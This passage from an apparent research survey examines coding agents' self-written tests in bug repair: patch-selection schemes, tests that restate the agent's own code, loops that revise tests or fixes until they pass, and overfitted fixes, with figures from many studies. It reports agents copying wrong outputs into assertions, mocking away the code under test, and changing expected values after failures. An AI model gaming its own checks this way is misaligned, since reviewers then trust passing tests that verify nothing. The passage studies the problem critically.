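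Passerine chooses among the surviving patches by majority vote. It groups patches that are identical apart from names and spacing, then picks one from the largest group, with ties going to the shorter patch. This makes patches with tests less likely to be chosen, because two runs often produce the same fix but seldom the same test. Patches with tests therefore end up in many small groups, and their extra length puts them at a disadvantage in ties.

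Suppose that nine patches for the username bug survive. Four strip the newline before matching, which is wrong, and have no test. Three replace `$` with `\Z` and have no test. Two make the same replacement and each add a differently written test. Cheng and colleagues compared four selectors, which would handle these patches as follows:

- The default selector compares whole patches. The largest group is the four wrong ones, so it picks a wrong fix.
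- The dual-level selector groups patches by their fix and by whether they contain a test. The groups have four, three and two members, and it also picks a wrong fix.
- The ranked selector groups patches by their fix alone. The correct fix wins by five to four, and within that group the selector prefers a patch with a test.
- The reject-no-test selector discards the seven patches without a test and picks the shorter of the other two.

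The researchers ran all four selectors on the 2,400 free-order patches. In the table, precision is the share of selected patches that have the property in the column heading. Recall is the share of bugs for which the selector picked such a patch, counting only bugs that had at least one.

| Selector | Plausible fix: precision | Plausible fix: recall | Both plausible: precision | Both plausible: recall |
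| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 30% | 81% | 8% | 57% |
| Dual-level | 32% | 79% | 10% | 60% |
| Ranked | 31% | 76% | 16% | 71% |
| Reject-no-test | 32% | 54% | 24% | 71% |

Requiring a test raised the precision of the selected fixes only from 30% to 32%, although 44% of all patches with a candidate test had a plausible fix. An easy bug can contribute up to 20 good patches to the 44%, but a selector picks only one patch per bug. Much of the factor of 3.6 may therefore reflect which bugs were easy rather than which of a bug's patches was right. Cheng and colleagues report that a candidate test also helps when comparing patches for the same bug, but the benefit in these results is small.

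The choice of selector mostly affects whether the reviewer gets a test. The ranked selector raises the share of patches in which both the fix and the test are plausible from 8% to 16%, and lowers recall for plausible fixes from 81% to 76%. Rejecting every patch without a test raises the share to 24% but lowers recall to 54%. Cheng and colleagues prefer the ranked selector because they would rather send reviewers a good fix without a test than send nothing.

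## Tests that restate the agent's own implementation

A passing test gives reviewers good reason to trust a fix only if the test could have failed on a wrong fix. A test that restates the agent's implementation takes its expected values from the new code instead of the issue, so it passes whether the code is right or wrong.

### How a wrong output becomes an expected value

Take an invented function that works out how many pages a website needs to list its items:

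```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page + 1
```

In Python, `//` divides and rounds down. A user files an issue because `page_count(20, 10)` returns 3, although 20 items fill exactly two pages of 10. An agent could go wrong as follows:

1. It deletes `+ 1`, so the function now returns `items // per_page`.
2. It tries the new code on the issue's example and one more input, with `print(page_count(20, 10), page_count(21, 10))`.
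3. It reads the output, `2 2`. The first number matches the issue. The issue doesn't mention 21 items, and the agent assumes that the second number is right too.
4. It copies both numbers into a test:

```python
def test_page_count():
    assert page_count(20, 10) == 2
    assert page_count(21, 10) == 2
```

The fix is wrong, because 21 items need a third page. The test still fails on the old code and passes on the agent's fix, so it is a candidate test. But it fails on a correct fix such as `math.ceil(items / per_page)`, which rounds up.

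The old code correctly returned 3 for 21 items, so the second assertion goes from fail to pass only because the agent broke something that used to work. Running the test on the buggy code doesn't reveal this, since a failure there shows only that the old and new versions behave differently.

### Formulas, mocks and private details

Copying an output is the most direct way to restate the code. An agent can also repeat its formula in the test:

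```python
def test_page_count():
    for items in range(100):
        assert page_count(items, 10) == items // 10
```

This test tries 100 inputs and looks thorough, but it compares the function with a copy of itself. There is nothing wrong with calculating expected values if the calculation is independent of the code. For example, the pages must have room for all the items, and one page fewer must not:

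```python
pages = page_count(items, 10)
assert pages * 10 >= items
assert (pages - 1) * 10 < items
```

Both conditions follow from what a page count means. The wrong fix violates the first condition when there is a single item, because it returns 0 pages.

A mock can keep the faulty code from running at all. Suppose the agent had moved its division into a new helper function, `full_pages`, in a file called `shop.py`:

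```python
def test_page_count():
    with patch("shop.full_pages", return_value=3):
        assert page_count(21, 10) == 3
```

Here the expected value is correct, but `patch` replaces the helper with a stand-in that always returns 3, so the test passes even though the real helper returns 2. On the old code, `patch` raises an error because there is no `full_pages` to replace. The test therefore fails before the agent's fix and passes after it without running the division. Mocks are useful for things a test can't easily run, such as a payment service, but not for the code the test is supposed to check.

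Other tests depend on details that another correct fix would not share. Examples are the earlier test that imported `ends_with_newline` and a test that checks for the exact error message "per_page must be positive" when the issue only requires an error. The agent's code may be entirely right, but such tests reject other correct code.

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates both kinds of harm with a function that should return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. If the code wrongly sorts the original list, a test copied from its behaviour can require that mistake. A test can also reject a correct program by requiring a particular order for items that rank equally, when the requirement specifies none.

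### How often models test what the code does

*Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviews 20 tools that use a language model to write oracles and finds that 75% include the program under test in the prompt. The model needs the function's name and arguments, but it can also work out from the code what the function currently returns.

Coding agents also usually have their new code available when they write tests. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) replayed runs of 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI and traced each block of changed lines to the step that wrote it. They studied only patches that passed the hidden tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 5,439 of these patches edited tests and had a usable record of when the agent made those edits. In 52.0% of them, the agent wrote all the tests it kept after its last needed change to the code.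 In another 31.3%, it wrote the first of those tests in the same step as that change. In the other 16.7%, it wrote at least one of them before that step.

Among patches that edited tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote a test before the fix in 62.6%, compared with 7.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. Across all models, only 8.7% of the runs show a test failing before the fix and passing after it.

The timing shows only that agents had the opportunity to copy. An agent that writes its test last can still take the expected value from the issue. Chen and colleagues counted many exact-value assertions, but those assertions don't show where the values came from either.

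*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) directly tested whether models base assertions on what code is intended to do or on what it actually does, using code from 24 Java projects. In correct code the two are the same, so a correct assertion doesn't show which one the model followed. The researchers therefore made small artificial changes to the code to create faulty versions. They paired correct and faulty code with correct and wrong assertions, in all four combinations, and asked the models to judge each assertion. In a second task, the models wrote the assertion themselves.

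The models mainly followed what the code did. In some cases they judged fewer than half of the assertions correctly. They did better at writing assertions than at judging them, by up to 13.29% on average. Accuracy was also up to 15.40% higher when the tests used developers' meaningful names, which are clues to what the code should do, instead of names from EvoSuite, an older test generator.

The four models, which include GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are now old. They also had at most the documentation as a guide to what the code should do, whereas a repair agent has an issue report. The experiment establishes the tendency but doesn't show how strong it is in current agents.

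The follow-up, *On the risk of coding before testing*, studies a situation closer to an agent's. The models' tests caught far fewer faults when the faulty solution was in the conversation. But the tests missed three quarters of the faults even when the model had not seen the code. Most of those misses must have another cause, such as tests with no input that triggers the fault.

### Why keeping only passing tests makes it worse

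Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, counted tests that require faulty behaviour. They took 145 changes that developers had merged into three Python projects and inserted small faults near the changed code. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a model could write a test that caught it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version, working from the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them. It could revise each test up to six times to make it pass on the faulty code and run the changed lines.

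The researchers ran each test on the faulty code and on the developers' original version of the change:

| Type of test | Faulty code | Original code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault-revealing | fail | pass | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | pass | fail | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | pass | pass | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fail | fail | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

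In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that required the error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. When tests that expect exceptions are excluded, fault-enforcing tests were still 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as fault-revealing ones.

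The procedure produces part of this gap. A test that passes on the faulty code can only be weak or fault-enforcing. The fault-revealing tests in the table are those the model failed to make pass after six rounds, and an ordinary generator would have thrown them away. The ratio therefore reflects the effect of treating every failing test as a broken test, not how strongly the model prefers faulty behaviour. Charoosaei and colleagues contrast this with a developer, who would investigate whether the test or the code is at fault.

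The faults were also artificial, and some were unrealistically obvious. An agent fixing a bug has an issue to consult, so a smaller share of its tests could well enforce faults. But an agent that revises a test until the test passes on a wrong fix follows the same procedure.

### Tests that hold unneeded edits in place

A test can also restate harmless code that nobody asked for. Suppose the agent fixes `page_count` correctly, but also adds a rule that a negative number of items gives 0 pages, and tests that rule. If a reviewer removes the rule, the test will fail, even though the issue never mentioned negative numbers.

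Goel and colleagues looked for such edits by undoing each block of changed code and rerunning the hidden tests. If the tests still passed, a model wrote small scripts to compare the patch with and without the block, and both with the developers' fix. They still counted the block as needed if the developers' fix behaved like the patch that included it. Of the 15,191 blocks, 2,717 were unneeded.

They then asked whether the agents' own tests could be used to remove these blocks. They simulated a procedure that removes any block the tests don't require, and it removed 1,899 of the 2,717 (69.9%). It kept 617 (22.7%) because the agents' tests required them, and 201 because it never removes the last block of code in a patch. In patches with both test edits and unneeded code, 37.8% of the test code blocks referred to a name found only in the unneeded code.

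The 22.7% comes from a simulation of all 6,724 patches, so it isn't a measured rate of restating. The researchers had no separate test command to rerun for 3,777 of these patches. In actual runs on 2,495 patches, the procedure removed 66.5% of the unneeded blocks, close to the simulated 69.9%. An unneeded block isn't necessarily wrong, since a maintainer might welcome a sensible rule for negative numbers along with its test. Because every patch had passed the hidden tests, we can learn little from the figure about tests that protect a wrong fix.

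### A feedback loop that asks for agreement with the code

*ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) describes an agent that writes tests for a change developers have already made. The agent receives the change but not the issue. It can call a tool that runs its tests on the code before and after the change and reports what went wrong.

If every test that passes on the new version also passes on the old one, the tool prompts the agent to make its assertions more specific. If no test passes on the new version, the tool prompts the agent to fix that first. According to Haratian and colleagues, the agent then typically rereads the new code or reruns the test to learn the correct behaviour, and adjusts its assertions to match.

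That is legitimate here because the new version is the developers' fix for an issue in SWE-bench Verified. Haratian and colleagues explicitly treat it as the specification, since the tests are meant to protect the new behaviour against later changes. With GPT-5-mini, the agent wrote at least one fail-to-pass test for 383 of 426 changes (89.9%). Four raters, two of them from the research team, rated the strength of the assertions in 70 of these tests at an average of 4.35 out of 5.

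The same loop would do damage if the new version were the agent's own unverified fix. Suppose the agent first wrote the correct assertion `page_count(21, 10) == 3`. It passes on the old code and fails on the agent's fix, which should warn the agent that the fix is wrong. But the tool reports that no test passes on the new version. The agent reruns the function, sees 2 and changes the 3 to a 2. The test now fails on the old version and passes on the new one, so the tool reports success.

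The tool cannot distinguish the two situations because it checks only how the test behaves on two versions of the code. Haratian and colleagues note that fail-to-pass measures sensitivity to a change, not whether the change is correct.

Liang and colleagues find the same danger in tools that repair failing tests. Fixing an import or a missing file doesn't change what the test checks, but replacing the expected value with the program's output can hide the error the test found. They recommend that tools require different evidence for the two kinds of repair. One study in their survey describes a "self-repair trap", in which repeated repair favours assertions that are easier to pass.

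### When recording current behaviour is useful

Developers have long used tests that record a program's current behavior, whether or not anyone has confirmed that it is right. The tools EvoSuite and Randoop generated such tests for Java before language models could. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) call the oracles in these tests "implementation-derived" and report that 17 of the 83 studies they reviewed relied mainly on them. These oracles catch later changes in behavior but miss bugs that are already present.

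Tests that record a program's current behaviour are valuable when someone reorganises code and wants its behaviour to stay the same. They also take little effort to write and work for programs that have no written specification. If a recorded value is wrong, the test still fails when the behaviour changes, so a developer can notice the change and decide which version was right.

Agents' tests protect fairly well against later changes that introduce faults. Goel and colleagues put 1,962 small faults into code that agents had patched. The agents' added tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's hidden tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 faults that the hidden tests missed. But the faults were departures from the agent's code, so a test that merely restated that code would have caught them too. The result therefore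 doesn't show whether the tests could have found a mistake in the fix itself.

The defence of tests that record existing output doesn't apply when someone uses such a test as evidence that new code is correct. If code has worked for years, there is some reason to trust its recorded output, but there is no such reason when an agent records the output of a function it edited a minute ago. The edited behaviour is also what the reviewer needs to check.

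Recording can be useful even in a bug fix if the agent records the old code's output before editing the code. The old `page_count` returned 3 for 21 items, and a test that recorded this would have failed on the wrong fix. The agent must leave out the inputs reported in the issue, though, because a test that recorded the old output of `page_count(20, 10)` would pass only if the bug remained.

### How to detect restating

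A reviewer can ask where each expected value came from. Mughal and Bilal centre their review on this question, asking what one would point to in defending the test's verdict. The issue supports `page_count(20, 10) == 2`, but only the agent's code supports `page_count(21, 10) == 2`, which is wrong because 21 items at 10 per page need three pages. Charoosaei and colleagues likewise advise developers to check expected values against the specification or the description of the change.

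A written description can itself depend on the code, however. Liang and colleagues point out that if a model generates a function's documentation from buggy code, a test based on that documentation still gets its expected values from the code.

The agent's run log can supply more evidence that a test restates the implementation. A number that appears first in the new code's output and then in an assertion is suspicious, as is an expected value that the agent changes right after the test fails. Neither is proof, because the agent may have worked out the value from the issue and run the code only to confirm it. For a stronger comparison, a separate model can write tests from the issue alone. If its tests disagree with the agent's, someone has to work out which expected value the issue supports.

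Deliberately breaking the code, as in mutation testing, reveals some forms of restating but not others. If someone changes the division inside `full_pages`, the test with the mock still passes, which shows that it never checked the division. The tests with copied outputs or a repeated formula would fail, as sound tests should, so the change would not reveal that they restate the code.

Liang and colleagues propose a more general check, which runs a set of tests T on many programs instead of one. Let P⁺ be a collection of programs known to satisfy the requirement and P⁻ a collection of programs known to be faulty. Two rates then describe the tests:

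RejectLegal(T) = |{p ∈ P⁺ : T fails on p}| / |P⁺|

DetectFault(T) = |{p ∈ P⁻ : T fails on p}| / |P⁻|

Good tests have low RejectLegal and high DetectFault. For `page_count`, suppose P⁺ contains three correct versions: one uses `math.ceil`, one adds `per_page - 1` before dividing, and one adds a page if there is a remainder. P⁻ contains the original bug, the agent's wrong fix with its `full_pages` helper, and a version that rounds to the nearest whole number.

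| Test | RejectLegal | DetectFault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 items give 2 pages | 0/3 | 1/3 |
| 20 items give 2 pages, 21 give 2 (copied) | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Repeated formula | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Mocked helper | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| 20 items give 2 pages, 21 give 3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| `assert False` | 3/3 | 3/3 |

Neither rate is enough by itself. On DetectFault alone, `assert False` would score as high as the best test in the table, and the test with the mock would score higher than the example from the issue. The test with the mock "detects" two faulty programs only because they have no function called `full_pages`. RejectLegal reveals this because the test also fails on the three correct programs, which don't have that function either.

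Both rates depend on which programs are in the collections. If every program in P⁺ used the same error message, a test requiring that exact message would look harmless. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend including different algorithms and different permitted outputs among the correct programs, and hiding the faulty ones from whoever writes the tests. They propose the two rates but report no measurements of their own. Measuring how often agents' tests reject correct fixes requires several independent fixes for each issue, and most repair benchmarks provide only one.

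## When the agent's tests pass and the fix is wrong

A wrong fix can pass even a test that takes its expected values from the issue, because the fix may work for the test's inputs and fail for others. Several studies have measured how often this happens. Their percentages look similar but refer to different groups of fixes.

### A test that tries one dictionary

Django's admin site, a built-in tool for managing a website's data, can display fields that hold data in the JSON text format. Gagaro reported in *JSONField are not properly displayed in admin when they are readonly* that the site showed `{"foo": "bar"}` with single quotes, which is invalid because JSON requires double quotes.

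Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, describe what happened when Agentless wrote a fix for this issue and e-Otter++ wrote a test. In shortened form, the test is:

```python
def test_json_display():
    shown = display_for_field({"foo": "bar"}, JSONField(), empty)
    assert shown == '{"foo": "bar"}'
```

The first fix failed this test, so a model revised it:

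```python
elif isinstance(field, JSONField):
    try:
        return json.dumps(value)
    except (TypeError, ValueError):
        return empty_value_display
```

Python's `json.dumps` writes a value as JSON. If it can't, the fix returns the placeholder that the site shows for an empty field. The revised fix passes the generated test, but the developers' hidden test tries four other values:

| Value in the field | Hidden test expects | Revised fix shows |
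| --- | --- | --- |
| `{'a': {'b': 'c'}}` | `{"a": {"b": "c"}}` | the same |
| `['a', 'b']` | `["a", "b"]` | the same |
| `'a'` | `"a"` | the same |
| `{('a', 'b'): 'c'}` | `{('a', 'b'): 'c'}` | the placeholder |

The last value is a dictionary whose key is a pair of strings. JSON doesn't allow such keys, so `json.dumps` raises a `TypeError`, and the fix displays the value as if the field were empty. The hidden test requires Python's own notation, which the old code used for dictionaries, so the fix broke a case that had worked.

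The generated test is correct, and its input and expected value come straight from the issue, but it doesn't cover any value that JSON can't represent. The issue did contain a hint. Gagaro advised against calling `json.dumps` directly because of invalid JSON, but didn't say what the site should show instead.

### Fixes that passed a generated test

Ahmed and colleagues ran the same pipeline on all 449 issues in TDD-Bench Verified, using two models that are now old. They counted a fix as overfitted if it passed the generated test but failed the hidden test or broke existing behaviour. Before any revision, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fixes passed their generated tests, and 50 of these (21.8%) were overfitted. For GPT-4o, 176 fixes passed and 58 of these (33.0%) were overfitted.

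These figures don't show whether the fix or the test was at fault, and the researchers did not try to separate the two. Some tests may have been too narrow, as in the JSON example, while others may have required the wrong behaviour. The fix and the test may also have shared mistakes, since e-Otter++ normally uses candidate fixes from Agentless to choose its test.

Low test coverage of the changed code is only a weak sign that a fix is wrong. Tests generated with Claude covered an average of 95% of the changed lines when the fix was good and 90% when it was overfitted.

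### Revising the code until the test passes

On the other 220 issues, Claude's fix failed the generated test. Ahmed and colleagues passed these to a loop that could revise either the fix or the test:

1. Run the test on the old code and on the fixed code. If it fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, stop.
2. Otherwise, show a model the output of both runs, the changed functions and the test, and ask whether to revise the code or the test.
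3. Have the model make the revision. It also sees the line that probably contains the bug, the relevant line of the issue and any function it has asked to read.
4. If the test still doesn't go from fail to pass, keep the new version only if its reward is higher than the old version's. Then repeat, up to 15 times in all.

In the notation used earlier, with R for the buggy repository and A for the agent's fix, the reward is

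reward = ⅓ · [exec(t, R) = F] + ⅓ · [exec(t, R∘A) = P] + ⅓ · coverage

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false. Coverage is the share of the fix's deleted and added lines that the test runs. A test that fails on both versions and covers 60% of those lines gets a reward of (1 + 0 + 0.6) / 3, or about 0.53. If a revision raises coverage to 90%, the reward rises to about 0.63 and the loop keeps the revision, although the test still fails on the fixed code.

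No part of the reward depends on what the issue asks for. The wrong fix for `page_count` in the previous section, together with the test that copied its output, would earn the maximum reward of 1. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the coverage term could also encourage fixes that follow the path the test happens to run.

The loop got 22 of Claude's 220 failing fixes to pass the agent's own tests, but 14 of the 22 still failed the hidden tests. One likely reason is that these were harder issues, on which the pipeline had already failed once. The model also usually changed the code to fit the test. It changed only the code in 18 of the 22 cases, only the test in 3, and both in 1. Because the loop stopped as soon as the test passed, code revised to pass a test that was too narrow needed to work only for the inputs in that test.

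The other 8 fixes passed the hidden tests, but the loop produced a net gain of only 5 resolved issues. One of the 8 had already passed the hidden tests before the loop started, and the loop turned two other correct fixes into wrong ones. The share of overfitted fixes among all those that passed a generated test rose from 21.8% to 25.5%, and for GPT-4o it rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

### Hiding the generated tests and revealing the developers' tests

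If the model fits its code to the test, hiding the test might help. Ahmed and colleagues tried telling the model only whether the test had passed, both with and without the additional information from step 3. The table covers only the fixes that the loop got to pass.

| Model | What the model saw | Newly passing | Passed hidden tests | Failed hidden tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | test and additional information | 22 | 8 | 14 (63.6%) |
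| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | additional information only | 18 | 5 | 13 (72.2%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | neither | 14 | 6 | 8 (57.1%) |
| GPT-4o | test and additional information | 22 | 9 | 13 (59.1%) |
| GPT-4o | additional information only | 17 | 5 | 12 (70.6%) |
| GPT-4o | neither | 16 | 5 | 11 (68.8%) |

Hiding the test reduced the number of overfitted fixes, but also the number of good ones. The share of fixes that failed the hidden tests went up in three of the four comparisons. With so few fixes in each row, the differences could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that hiding the test solves the problem. A model that learns only that the test has failed can still keep changing the code until the test passes.

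The researchers also gave the loop the developers' hidden tests. Of Claude's 223 fixes that passed these tests, 13 (5.8%) broke tests of existing behaviour, as did 22 of GPT-4o's 194 (11.3%). This is a best case, because an open issue rarely comes with such tests. The results suggest that better tests would remove much of the overfitting, but even the developers' tests for an issue don't check everything a fix might break.

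The issues remained hard even when the agent could see the hidden tests. Ahmed and colleagues report that Claude resolved 14 more issues with them, about 3% of the benchmark. That gain is uncertain because the totals behind it (229 before and 243 after) don't match the 210 resolved issues they report elsewhere for the same experiment.

### Percentages of different things

Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, looked for the same problem in recorded runs of SWE-agent and Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. In these runs, each system had written its own test. In SWE-agent, 17 to 26% of the patches passed that test but failed the benchmark's tests, compared with only 4 to 5% in Agentless.

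Ceka and colleagues credit the fixed steps in Agentless for its lower rate of wrong patches that pass the agent's own test. But they calculated that rate over all tasks with a patch, including those where the patch failed the test. If a system writes 100 patches, only 10 pass its own test, and 5 of those 10 are wrong, its rate is 5% even though half of the passing patches are wrong. Agentless patches passed their own tests less often than SWE-agent's, so its rate of 4 to 5% doesn't mean that 95% of its passing patches were right.

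*Done, But Still Working*, by Yang, Xue and colleagues at Huawei (2026), provides a third measurement, from eight open models, most of them much newer. The hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which a self-test passed. Most of these self-tests were the project's own, not ones the agent had written.

| Study | Test that passed | Percentage of what | Hidden tests failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
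| Ahmed and colleagues | generated by e-Otter++ | fixes that passed the test | 21.8% and 33.0% |
| Ceka and colleagues, SWE-agent | written by the agent | all tasks with a patch | 17 to 26% |
| Ceka and colleagues, Agentless | written by the pipeline | all tasks with a patch | 4 to 5% |
| Yang and colleagues | mostly the project's tests | runs with a passing self-test | about 30% |

Of the 229 issues where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fix passed, 50 had overfitted fixes, or 21.8%. Dividing by all 449 issues instead would give 11.1%, but a pass would be no more trustworthy. Only the percentages from Ahmed and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues measure how often a fix is wrong when its test has passed, which is what a reviewer would want to know. Their percentages aren't directly comparable, because the tests, models and tasks differ.

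### What agents do after their tests pass

Yang and colleagues studied whether agents should stop when their tests pass. They collected about 6,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks, reconstructed the patch as it stood after each command, and ran the hidden tests on these intermediate versions. This shows when a patch became correct and whether later edits broke it.

They counted a command as a self-test if it ran a recognised test program, such as pytest, after the agent had changed the code. It passed if the output reported passing tests and no failures. Qwen3.6-27B, the main model, kept working for a long time after its first pass:

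| | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with a passing self-test | 60% | 90% |
| Further commands after the first pass | 18 | 44 to 51 |
| Share of those runs' cost after the first pass | 42% | 66% |
| Final patch identical to the patch at the first pass | 80 to 87% | 55 to 58% |

In mini-SWE-agent, most of the extra work was running more tests, writing new test scripts and cleaning up, and it rarely fixed a wrong patch. Among runs with a passing self-test, 25 to 34% had a wrong patch when the test first passed, but only 2 to 6% had a wrong patch that the agent later repaired.

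The extra work was more useful in SWE-agent. Across 386 runs, 24 patches that were wrong at the first pass later became correct, while 3 correct patches became wrong. Submitting every patch at the first pass would have cut the cost by 59.9% but lowered the share of resolved tasks by 5.4 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues break this loss into three factors:

loss = r · u · δ

Here r is the share of runs with a pass, u is the share of those runs in which the patch later changes, and δ is the number of repaired patches minus the number of broken ones, divided by the number that changed. For SWE-agent the loss is roughly 0.90 × 0.44 × 0.14, or 5.5 points, which matches the measured loss apart from rounding. The edits in mini-SWE-agent were about as useful, with a δ of 0.12, but the patch changed much less often after a pass.

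For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was negative. After a pass, the model broke correct patches more often than it repaired wrong ones, so stopping at the first pass would have raised its share of resolved tasks by 1.7 points. Whether an agent should keep working after a pass therefore depends on the model as well as the scaffold.

The agent was a poor judge of when to stop. When the researchers asked Qwen3.6-27B at its first passing self-test whether to submit, it chose to submit in only 6 to 7% of 439 cases. In 61 to 72% of the cases where it carried on, the patch already passed the hidden tests. A fresh copy of the model, which saw only the issue, the patch and the test result, was also too cautious. It marked 160 of 272 already correct patches as needing more work.

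### How much a pass says about the fix

What a pass is worth depends partly on which tests the agent ran. Yang and colleagues classified the first passing self-test in 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B by comparing it with the location of the hidden tests:

| What the agent ran | Share of runs | Patch passed the hidden tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The file or module that contains the hidden tests | 52% | 72% |
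| Other tests in the project | 21% | 60% |
| Only its own script | 5% | 60% |
| Could not be classified | 22% | 70% |

Running tests in the right part of the project helped, but 28% of the patches tested this way still failed. The existing tests there had also passed while the bug was present.

The row for the agent's own scripts covers only about 45 runs because the rule for detecting self-tests misses most scripts. Yang and colleagues therefore tried a broader rule that also counted any Python script that ran without reporting an error as a pass. Stopping at the first such pass lowered Qwen3.6-27B's share of resolved tasks by 8.7 points, so a clean script run was a less reliable signal than a pass on the project's tests.

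A 70% success rate after a passing self-test is informative only if it is higher than the overall success rate. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B resolved 66 to 75% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks, whether or not the researchers had detected a passing self-test. On these figures, a pass is very weak evidence that the fix is correct. The comparison is rough, because runs without a detected pass may still have included other checks, and some groups of tasks are easier than others.

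*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build features in stages, compares attempts at the same stage of a task. In 161 cases, some attempts ended with a passing self-test and others with a failing one. The hidden tests for the new behaviour passed in 52.9% of the attempts with a passing self-test and 47.9% of those with a failing one. This 5-point difference is small, although the agents were building features rather than fixing bugs.

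Passing self-tests were least reliable when the agent was building on faulty code. Overall, 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, but after a failed stage only 24.5% did. Agents in *FeatureArc* also usually dismissed failing self-tests.

These results are much weaker than the one at Google, where a candidate test raised the odds of a plausible fix by a factor of 3.6. But a candidate test must fail on the buggy code, and neither Yang and colleagues nor *FeatureArc* required this of self-tests.

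Hidden tests can also reject correct fixes, as the Pylint test in the first section did. Lieret and colleagues describe another test that accepts only `(2, 18)` for the version string "2.18.1", although `(2, 18, 1)` would be just as correct. In *FeatureArc*, 18.1% of stage failures occurred because the hidden tests did not compile with the agent's code, often because a function was missing or had the wrong argument types.

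Other hidden tests are too lenient. Ceka and colleagues found that agents resolved issues with two to five hidden fail-to-pass tests much less often than issues with at most one, though the two groups were about equally difficult. Some fixes that passed a single hidden test might therefore have failed if the developers had written more tests. The true share of wrong fixes among those that pass the agent's own test could be lower or higher than the measured rates.

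### Defects that nobody thought to test

A fix can also introduce a defect even when it passes the agent's tests, the project's tests and the developers' new tests. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected such cases in a benchmark called Foresight-SWE. Each of its 212 tasks comes from a pair of changes that developers merged. The first made a requested improvement but introduced a defect, and the second repaired that defect, typically about three months later.

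The agent receives only a description of the first task, but its code has to pass the tests from both changes. Across eleven models, agents resolved the first task in 60.7% of cases on average, but resolved it and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both in 24.5%.

In one task, the agent had to change the order in which a library sets up a class from a list of fields. Users can supply a function that adjusts this list, and many of these functions return a generator, a Python object that yields its values only once. In the new order, the library reads the values twice and gets nothing the second time. A one-line change that stores the values in a tuple first prevents this, but all eleven models missed it. A test whose function returned a list would have passed, because a list can be read more than once.

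Patel and colleagues then gave five of the models a description of the defect and the code as it stood just before the developers repaired it. The models fixed 91.2% of these defects on average, but when they had to foresee the defect, they succeeded in only 19.9% of cases. The second task also required the agent to complete the original change, but even ignoring that requirement, the models passed on average only 27.6% of the tests for the later defect. They evidently had more difficulty noticing the problem than repairing it.

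The low scores don't show that agents are worse at this than people. Patel and colleagues chose only changes in which the developers had introduced the defect, so those developers would score zero on the same measure.

The researchers also tried prompting three models to look for edge cases that the description didn't mention, or to review their finished patches. In the table, "both" is the share of tasks in which the agent resolved the original task and avoided the defect.

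| Model | Instruction | Original task | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | look for edge cases | 82.6% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | review the patch | 69.8% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | standard | 77.8% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | look for edge cases | 75.5% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | review the patch | 68.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | standard | 59.9% | 17.0% |
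| Claude Sonnet 5 | look for edge cases | 44.8% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | review the patch | 57.1% | 18.4% |

Looking for edge cases helped the two stronger models avoid considerably more defects and barely hurt their performance on the original task, but it made Claude Sonnet 5 worse at both. Reviewing the patch prevented more defects but also broke more solutions that had worked. In one task from aiohttp, a Python library for web requests, Claude Opus 5 identified the defect in advance when prompted to look for edge cases, but its extra changes failed the tests for the original task.

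Agents prompted to look for edge cases were also told to check them with a scratch script. Patel and colleagues scored only the final code, not these scripts or any other tests the agents wrote, so their results don't show how often an agent thought of the right case but tested it badly, or whether better tests would have exposed the defects.

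## Scoring tests against many correct and incorrect fixes, and training on the score

A test that fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference fix has given the right verdict on two programs. Someone who uses it to judge a new fix needs the right verdict on a third. Take this test for `page_count`, the invented function from earlier that works out how many pages a list fills:

```python
def test_page_count():
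    assert page_count(20, 10) == 2
    with pytest.raises(ZeroDivisionError):
        page_count(20, 0)
```

Suppose that the reference fix is `math.ceil(items / per_page)`. The test gives these results on four versions of the function:

| Version | Correct? | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original bug, `items // per_page + 1` | no | fail |
| The reference fix | yes | pass |
| `items // per_page`, which returns 2 for 21 items | no | pass |
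| The reference formula, plus a `ValueError` if `per_page` is 0 | yes | fail |

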